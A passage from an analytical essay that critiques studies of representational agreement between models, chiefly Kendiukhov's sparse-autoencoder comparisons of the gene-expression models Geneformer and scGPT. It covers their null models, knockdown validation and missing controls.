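The models were more alike on the problems that most of them failed. The difference was similar after adding the two models with at least 70 billion parameters. Usama and Chang conclude that similarity reflects how models process their input, not a shared way of reasoning. They suggest that mathematics is an exception because it has few correct methods, so successful models must share them.

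CKA is a weak basis for this conclusion because even unrelated layers score higher by chance when there are fewer inputs. The difference between 201 and 224 problems could change this chance level by at most about 0.03, which is too small to matter much. But the groups within a single subject are smaller and may be very unequal in size. If activations vary in about 100 effective directions, unrelated layers score about 0.78 on 30 problems and 0.56 on 80. Unequal groups could therefore produce a gap in either direction, including the reversal in mathematics.

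Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem and supports the overall result. But the hard and easy groups may contain different mixtures of subjects, or the hard problems may be worded more alike. If untrained copies of the models showed the same gap, that would reveal an effect of wording.

Even a real gap would be weak evidence about reasoning, because Usama and Chang recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps towards a solution.

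#### Can a probe find correctness in another model?

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Usama and Chang trained one on model A to predict whether A would answer correctly, then used it on model B's activations to predict whether B would. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. That is a gain of about three percentage points, or 25 problems in 800.

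The probe beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models, so the gain is probably not a fluke, although the pairs overlap and so are not independent tests. But if most models do badly on one subject, the probe could predict failure just by detecting that subject. Training and testing the probe within a single subject would remove this shortcut.

#### What happens when researchers remove the shared information?

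To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the directions that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. They first used the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 1.5% of answers changed. If the test covered all 14 models, that is about one answer out of 70.

A larger test used eight models and problems that at least ten of the 14 models had solved. Between 3% and 7% of answers changed, with an average of 5.5%. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it to produce their answers.

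That conclusion applies only to the directions the researchers removed, which predict whether a model will succeed. A model doesn't need such a prediction to answer a question. The features that represent the facts of the problem could be shared and essential, and this experiment would leave most of them in place. The researchers also removed the directions at only one layer, so later layers might rebuild them.

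The 5.5% figure also needs a control. Researchers could remove the same number of random directions, matched for variance, and count how many answers change. If about 5% changed, the correctness directions would have no special role. If almost none changed, the 5.5% would be a small but real effect.

### Checking consensus features against an outside test

A direct way to find out whether agreement identifies correct features is to test features that recur and features that don't, and compare how often each kind passes. The procedure has six steps:

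1. Choose an outside test before matching any features. It should draw on evidence that neither model learned from.
2. Extract features from model A and look for each one in model B under a stated matching rule. Use several SAEs on B.
3. Label each of A's features as consensus or single-model.
4. Test a random sample from both groups, without telling the person who scores the test which group a feature came from.
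5. Subtract the pass rate of single-model features from that of consensus features. The difference is the gain from agreement.
6. Repeat the calculation among features of similar frequency. Common features are often easier to match, and they may also be easier to confirm.

For illustration, suppose a researcher tests 400 features:

| | Consensus features that pass | Single-model features that pass | Gain |
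|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | 78 of 120 (65%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | 0 |
| Rare features | 12 of 30 (40%) | 76 of 190 (40%) | 0 |
| All features | 90 of 150 (60%) | 115 of 250 (46%) | 14 points |

With pass rates p and group sizes n, the standard error of the gain is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which is about 5 points here. The overall gain of 14 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes entirely from frequency. Once the researcher knows how common a feature is, finding it in model B adds nothing.

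The same table gives the weight of the second model, which was an assumption in the earlier Bayesian example. Consensus features make up 44% of the features that pass (90 of 205) and 31% of those that fail (60 of 195), so the weight is about 1.4 (0.44 divided by 0.31). Among common features alone, consensus features make up 67% of both groups, so the weight is exactly 1. The weight is also 1 among rare features.

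*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides the data for a similar calculation on answers, although it mostly measures a model's agreement with itself. The study drew 50 answers to each graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was right 52% of the time. The overall rate was 48%, and the high-agreement cases made up 77% of the total, so the remaining cases must have been right about 35% of the time, a difference of about 17 points. The same calculation gives about 34 points for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. Agreement can therefore be informative, but how informative varies widely, and an answer with high agreement can still be wrong almost half the time.

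Consensus can also improve on single-model answers and still be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often repeated the error. Researchers who keep only consensus features could discard correct features in the same way, especially if one model is much better than the others.

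A researcher can also use the six steps to check whether a model uses its features, but with a different test. The researcher removes each feature from model A, measures the change in the output, and compares it with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. Consensus features will pass more often than other features if models tend to share the features they rely on. The researcher should report results for correctness and use separately, because a pathology model may rely heavily on a feature that detects a hospital's staining and gives no accurate information about the cancer.

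An outside test can let a false feature pass if its answer key comes from the same textbooks that the models learned from, because both can then contain the same mistakes. New measurements are safer, such as experiments that reduce a gene's activity and record what changes in the cell.

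## A worked case: two models of gene expression

Kendiukhov's 2026 studies of Geneformer and scGPT compare the two models' features and representation spaces, and check some of the results against gene-knockdown experiments. Some of the agreement between the models holds up well, but in other places its cause is unclear because a control is missing.

Both models learn from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell. The count indicates the gene's expression level, or roughly how active the gene is. The models treat a cell somewhat as a language model treats a text, with genes in place of words. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes, ranked by each gene's expression level relative to its usual level. scGPT receives each gene together with its expression level.

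### From genes to pairs of processes

To build an atlas of features, Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models. Each SAE had k = 32 and four times as many dictionary entries as the layer had dimensions. This gave 82,525 active features for Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 for scGPT's 12.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether the list contained more genes from a known biological process than expected by chance. The processes came from five public databases, including Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. One Geneformer feature, whose top genes included MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, was labelled as DNA replication and repair. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's received at least one label.

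In the circuit study, Kendiukhov traced how features affect one another by ablation, which means removing a feature and observing what changes. For each starting feature, the procedure was:

1. Run a cell through the model and encode the activations at the feature's layer with the SAE.
2. Set the feature to zero, and change the layer's activations by the difference this makes to the SAE's reconstruction.
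3. Run the remaining layers and record how every later feature changes.
4. Repeat for 200 cells. Keep a connection if the average change, divided by the standard deviation of the changes, is above 0.5 in either direction, and if more than 70% of cells change in the same direction.

The score in step 4 measures consistency more than size. A tiny change that is nearly the same in every cell can score very high.

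Kendiukhov ran Geneformer under three conditions and scGPT under one. K562 is a leukaemia cell line that laboratories can grow indefinitely, and Tabula Sapiens is an atlas of cells from normal human tissues. The last column covers only connections between two labelled features, and gives the share in which both features have at least one database term in common.

| Model | Cells | SAEs trained on | Starting features | Connections | Common term |
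|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 120 | 52,116 | 52.9% |
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 90 | 8,298 | 68.8% |
| Geneformer | Tabula Sapiens | K562 and Tabula Sapiens | 90 | 5,098 | 68.5% |
| scGPT | Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 90 | 31,380 | 53.0% |

The study then compared connections by their labels. If removing a "DNA repair" feature changes a "cell cycle" feature, the result is the ordered pair DNA repair → cell cycle. A pair counts as consensus if it occurs in scGPT and in at least one of the Geneformer conditions.

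This applies the shared-label rule to both ends of a connection. If a process involves 100 genes, two matched features could each have five of those genes in their top 20 without sharing any.

### 1,142 shared pairs

Kendiukhov found 13,698 distinct pairs in Geneformer and 3,511 in scGPT, with 1,142 in both. The shared pairs are 8% of Geneformer's, 33% of scGPT's, and 7% of the 16,067 pairs found in either model. The 8% looks especially low because scGPT has too few pairs to match more than 26% of Geneformer's.

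The overlap may also be lower because most of the Geneformer pairs come from leukaemia cells, while all of the scGPT pairs come from normal tissue. Comparing scGPT with only the Geneformer condition that used Tabula Sapiens cells would remove this difference.

To test the overlap against chance, Kendiukhov shuffled the labels 1,000 times and got 107.3 shared pairs on average. The real count was 10.6 times that average (p < 0.001, about the lowest value 1,000 shuffles can give).

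The 10.6 depends on the null model. The simplest one treats every ordered pair of the study's 1,126 process labels as equally likely, which gives an expected overlap of

13,698 × 3,511 / 1,126² ≈ 38

With this null, the enrichment would be 30-fold. Since the label shuffle produced almost three times as many matches, it must have kept at least some of the differences in how common the labels are. But Kendiukhov describes it only as "random label permutation", without specifying how much of those differences it kept. As with the "punctuation" labels earlier, broad labels could give the models many shared pairs even if their connections are unrelated.

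Suppose the same tenth of the labels fills half of the first and half of the second positions in both models' pairs. Chance alone would then produce about 291 shared pairs.

The choice of starting features could have a similar effect. Kendiukhov chose the features with the richest labels in both models, using the same databases. If each feature has one label, scGPT's pairs can begin with at most 90 different labels and Geneformer's with at most 300. Suppose all of scGPT's first labels are also among Geneformer's, and the second labels are random. The expected overlap is then at least

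3,511 × (13,698 / 300) / 1,126 ≈ 142

| Null model | Expected shared pairs | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of labels equally likely | 38 | 30-fold |
| Kendiukhov's label shuffle | 107 | 10.6-fold |
| Illustration: both models start from the same labels | 142 | 8-fold |
| Illustration: a tenth of the labels fills half the places | 291 | 3.9-fold |

The real count exceeds all four, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole overlap. The size of the excess is uncertain, particularly because the last two effects could occur together. A stricter shuffle would leave each model's starting labels in place and swap the labels of the affected features only among themselves, which would preserve both sets of frequencies.

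The count may also depend on an unexplained selection of connections. For the first Geneformer condition, Kendiukhov's totals for the four starting layers add up to 164,872 connections. The methods describe the combined graph as the union of all significant connections, but it has only 52,116. For scGPT, the totals add up to 102,547, and the combined graph has 31,380. If about two-thirds of the connections were removed before the comparison, that could have raised or lowered the overlap.

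### Labels and the comparisons built on them

Kendiukhov also suggests that the close agreement between 52.9% and 53.0% in the first table reflects how biological knowledge is organised. But the agreement depends on which Geneformer condition one chooses. When both models process Tabula Sapiens cells, the figures are 68.5% and 53.0%. Within Geneformer, the share hardly changed with the input cells but rose by 16 points with different SAEs, so the match at 53% could easily be a coincidence. These percentages also have no shuffled baseline, and some pairs of features share more than 100 database terms, so sharing one may not mean much.

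Pairs involving disease-related processes were also 3.59 times as likely to be shared by the two models. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the models encode such biology more robustly. But the categories were so broad that 1,073 of the 1,126 labels counted as disease-related, leaving only 53 for comparison. Disease-related processes also had a median of 14 connections, compared with 3 for the others, and a process with more connections has more chances to match, whether or not it is related to disease.

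The consensus count could not include features without labels. Only 38% of the connections were between two labelled features, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that results for the best-labelled features may not hold for the rest.

A follow-up study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced all 4,065 features that were active often enough at one Geneformer layer. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no label, which Kendiukhov calls annotation bias in the earlier selection. Unlabelled features were no more common in the top 20 than among all the traced features, 46% of which had no label. But choosing by label would still have excluded these eight, and nobody has checked whether scGPT has counterparts to them.

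### Three retrieval rates for the same kind of data

The 141-hypothesis study compares the models' representation spaces. Kendiukhov ran cells from lung and immune tissue through both models and averaged each gene's activations over the cells, giving each gene one point in each space. Each comparison used about 320 genes that both models accept as input.

Kendiukhov reduced the activations to between 10 and 20 main directions, then aligned the two spaces with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The average canonical correlation was 0.80. Unrelated data of this size would give about 0.2, so the small number of genes can't explain the high correlation.

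Kendiukhov then took each gene's point in one model and checked whether the nearest point in the other model was the same gene. The two matched for 72% of genes, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. But 19 other methods for finding corresponding genes all scored below 1%. Kendiukhov concludes that the models agree on the shape of gene space but that individual genes cannot be translated between them.

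The second half of that conclusion conflicts with the 72% result, in which individual genes were translated successfully. The most likely explanation is that the methods start with different information.

| Method | Knows which genes correspond while fitting | Correct genes |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, which allows any linear map | Yes | 72% |
| Procrustes, which allows only rotation | Yes | 40% |
| 19 correspondence methods | Often not | Under 1% |

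One of the 19 methods, Gromov–Wasserstein transport, compares only the distances within each model. If four genes lie at the corners of a square in both models, distances can't show which corner in one model corresponds to which corner in the other. Genes that take part in the same process may also have nearly the same distances to everything else, so a method that doesn't use gene names can easily confuse them. These ambiguities don't explain every failure, because at least one of the 19 methods started from some known pairs. In practice, though, researchers know the genes' names, so they don't have to infer which genes correspond.

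The fitting could have raised the 72% score if Kendiukhov tested the map on the same genes used to fit it. A cleaner test would fit the map on half of the genes and try to retrieve the other half.

#### What could make the arrangements similar

A gene's average activation depends partly on the cells that express it. In the data given to either model, genes specific to T cells appear together in T cells and are mostly absent elsewhere. Both models also take expression as a direct input, as a rank in Geneformer and a level in scGPT. Even untrained copies might therefore separate strongly expressed genes from weakly expressed ones.

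Results from other tasks make this concern more serious. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) applied linear methods to carefully normalised expression data. These methods matched or nearly matched the best results on several common benchmarks, and beat foundation models on tasks with new cell types and species. Souza and Mehta conclude that simple representations can capture much of the biological structure in these benchmarks.

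The raw-input baseline would be an arrangement of the 320 genes by their correlations in the original expression data. If this baseline agreed with each model as well as the models agree with each other, co-expression alone could explain the models' agreement.

### Which signals survive stricter null models

Most of the 141 hypotheses concern scGPT alone. They are about whether the positions of genes indicate which genes regulate which. A language model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests, and used the results to choose what to test next. Kendiukhov reports both negative and positive results and checks the findings against a series of null models.

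In the table, the diffusion distance between two genes is short when a random walk along nearest-neighbour links can easily get from one to the other. The gain is the increase in the probability that a regulatory pair of genes scores higher than a non-regulatory pair.

| Null model | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate across genes | The range of values in each coordinate | Loops in the gene arrangement are significant in 11 or 12 of 12 layers |
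| Shuffle the regulatory labels | The number of regulatory pairs | Controls for how common such pairs are |
| Rewire the links between neighbours | How many neighbours each gene has | Loops are significant in none of 24 tests |
| Shuffle labels among equally co-expressed pairs | Co-expression and number of neighbours | Gain from diffusion distance falls from 0.017 to 0.008 and is significant in only one of three tissue datasets |
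| Compare with the highest threshold from any null | The strongest rival explanation | Average margin is −0.005, so the signal falls just short |

In the last test, the margin was +0.012 for immune tissue, −0.008 for lung, and −0.023 for a second lung dataset. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have more clearly separated regulatory programmes, or that the databases may cover immune genes better. A comparison of regulatory patterns between the two models was also significant only in immune tissue.

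About 40 hypotheses had results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of them survived their main null model, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest audit. If the 141 tests had been independent and there were no real effects, a 5% threshold would have produced about seven positive results. The tests were not independent, because nearly all of the later ones tried to improve on the same earlier measure, so the hypotheses that survived the strictest audit shouldn't be counted as separate discoveries.

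Adding more biological information did not make the results more reliable. The strongest finding came from combining the positions of genes with a database of which regulators activate or repress which genes, and it passed in every group of tests. As Kendiukhov added information from other databases, the gain grew from 0.094 to 0.134, but the number of groups that passed the null fell to zero. The added information also helped the null models explain the result.

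The control for co-expression matters most for agreement between Geneformer and scGPT. Kendiukhov does not report this control for the canonical correlation of 0.80. One could apply it by comparing the models' gene distances only among pairs with similar co-expression. If the distances still agreed, the models would share something that co-expression doesn't explain.

### What the two models learned from

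The argument from agreement assumes that the models learned separately. Kendiukhov describes Geneformer as trained on about 30 million cells to predict the next token, and scGPT as trained on about 33 million cells to predict masked genes. This description of Geneformer is wrong for the version used in these studies, which has 18 layers and 316 million parameters.

In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe how they built that version. They collected about 104 million human cells, hid 15% of the genes in each cell, and trained the model to identify the hidden genes from the others. Helical's list of available models gives the same corpus for the 18-layer version.

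The 30 million figure belongs to the original Geneformer of 2021. That model also learned by predicting hidden genes, according to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, so neither version was trained by next-token prediction. The software class Kendiukhov used to run Geneformer is also for masked prediction.

scGPT learned to fill in hidden expression levels, which its developers had first sorted into discrete steps, as *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* explains. The objectives are therefore more alike than Kendiukhov's description suggests. One model has to name a hidden gene and the other has to estimate a hidden level, and both can do better by learning which genes are active together.

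#### How much the corpora overlap

The 33 million cells in scGPT's corpus came from normal human tissue in the public CELLxGENE collection, according to the survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*. Chen and colleagues also used public data, and they removed repeated studies from their corpus because researchers often deposit the same study in several databases.

The sizes of the two corpora limit the possible overlap:

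| Share of scGPT's cells also in Geneformer's corpus | Cells in both | Share of Geneformer's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 million | 16% |
| 90% | 30 million | 29% |
| 100% | 33 million | 32% |

A value in the upper half of this range seems most likely, because Geneformer's corpus is larger, covers a wide range of tissues, and draws on the same kind of public data. Most of scGPT's training cells were probably also in Geneformer's corpus, while at least two-thirds of Geneformer's cells were not in scGPT's. Researchers could replace this estimate with a count by matching the studies in the two corpora.

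Even the cells that differed were measured with similar instruments. Chen and colleagues found that Geneformer's representation of a gene stayed much the same across sequencing platforms, ways of preserving cells, and versions of the processing software. This makes differences between laboratories a less likely cause of the agreement. Weaknesses common to the whole technique, such as its tendency to miss genes that a cell expresses only weakly, could still be a cause.

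Other similarities could also explain the agreement. Both models are transformers, Kendiukhov trained their SAEs with the same settings, and the labels come from the same databases.

The corpora also affect how to read the tests on K562 cells. Chen and colleagues excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines from Geneformer's corpus because mutations may change what their genes do, and scGPT's corpus contained normal cells. K562 is a leukaemia cell line, so it is unfamiliar to both models. Kendiukhov suggests that Geneformer's connections were more one-sided on Tabula Sapiens cells because those cells were unfamiliar. Those cells were less familiar to the SAEs, but K562 was unfamiliar to Geneformer itself.

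### The knockdown tests

CRISPRi is a technique for reducing the activity of a chosen gene. A public dataset of about 640,000 K562 cells records how other genes respond to these knockdowns, which provides an independent check on the models' connections.

Kendiukhov turned the connections between features into predictions about their top genes. If removing feature A lowers feature B, then knocking down one of A's genes should lower B's genes. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, and for 57.3% of the predictions based on consensus pairs.

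The odds of a correct direction are 1.34 for consensus predictions and 1.29 for all predictions. By this measure, the second model's weight is only about 1.04, compared with 4 for the independent model in the Bayesian example.

Even the 56.4% may not reflect knowledge of individual genes. Kendiukhov compares it with a chance level of 50%, which is right only if increases and decreases are equally common in the predictions or in the measurements. If a share a of the predictions and a share b of the measured changes are decreases, unrelated predictions will be right with probability

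ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Between 65% and 89% of the models' connections were negative, depending on the condition. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, the two would agree in direction 56% of the time by chance. A fair baseline would come from shuffling the predictions among genes, which keeps the number of increases and decreases the same.

Two other results from the same test were also close to chance. The sizes of the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 knocked-down genes, the genes that responded were significantly enriched among the predicted targets, but an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about 30 such results by chance.

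The consensus test also needs to be compared with simpler predictors. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tried to identify which genes respond to a knockdown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Geneformer's attention patterns scored 0.70, about the same as correlations between genes. A gene's variance across cells scored 0.88 without using any information about which gene was knocked down. Part of the small consensus advantage could also come from the kinds of genes in consensus pairs.

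#### Transcription factors

In a separate test in the atlas, Kendiukhov examined only Geneformer. The test covered 100 knockdowns, including 48 of transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. At least one SAE feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases. But the responding features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells together to find out whether the original SAEs were at fault. At the same layer, the number of transcription factors that passed rose from 3 to 5, but none passed with both sets of SAEs. We would expect this if most of the passes were luck.

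Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer's representations rather than in the SAEs. The choice of cells could also explain it, since the model had not trained on the cell type used in the test. The test was also fairly weak, with 20 cells per knockdown and a database that, as Kendiukhov notes, records only a fraction of true regulatory relationships. According to the circuit study, CRISPRi data also show the cell after it has settled into a new state, which can hide the immediate effects of a knockdown. For these reasons, the models may contain some regulatory knowledge that the test missed, but that doesn't make agreement between them a better way to find it.

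#### Whether the models use the features

In another experiment for the atlas, Kendiukhov removed 50 labelled features from each model and measured the effect on its output. In Geneformer, removing a feature typically changed the output for genes in the feature's own process 2.36 times as much as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of a specific effect.

The scGPT result is hard to interpret because the original expression levels had not been saved. Kendiukhov instead gave every gene the same level, which removed much of the information scGPT normally uses. There is therefore evidence that Geneformer uses specific features to make predictions about the matching genes, but no fair test of whether scGPT does.

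### Verdicts and missing controls

| Claim | Verdict | Control still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The models share more labelled process pairs than chance | Supported, but the size of the excess is uncertain | A shuffle that keeps the starting labels and label frequencies |
| The models contain the same features | Not tested | Matching by activation, with retrained SAEs as a reference |
| The models arrange genes similarly | Well supported for the genes sampled | Retrieval of genes left out of the fitting |
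| The shared arrangement reflects real biology | Plausible for co-expression, unproven for anything more | Raw expression data and untrained copies as baselines |
| About 53% of connections join related processes in any model | Contradicted when both models process Tabula Sapiens cells | A shuffled baseline |
| The models encode disease biology more robustly | Unsettled | A comparison of processes with equal numbers of connections |
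| Agreement identifies causal regulation | Not supported | A baseline with the same balance of increases and decreases |

On the last claim, Kendiukhov reaches a similar verdict, and describes the improvement from consensus as minimal.

Several of these controls would take little work. Both models can process the same genes in the same Tabula Sapiens cells, so a researcher could correlate feature activations directly, gene by gene and cell by cell. The main restriction is that scGPT reads at most 1,200 genes per cell in this setup. This comparison would include the unlabelled features and test whether two features labelled "DNA repair" respond to the same genes.

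The trained SAEs and the code are public. Kendiukhov's tracing took about 15 hours on Apple hardware, including only 37 minutes for scGPT. Repeating it with untrained copies of the models would require new SAEs but no new pretraining. Testing the effect of shared data would take far more compute, because it would require retraining at least one of the models on cells the other had never seen.
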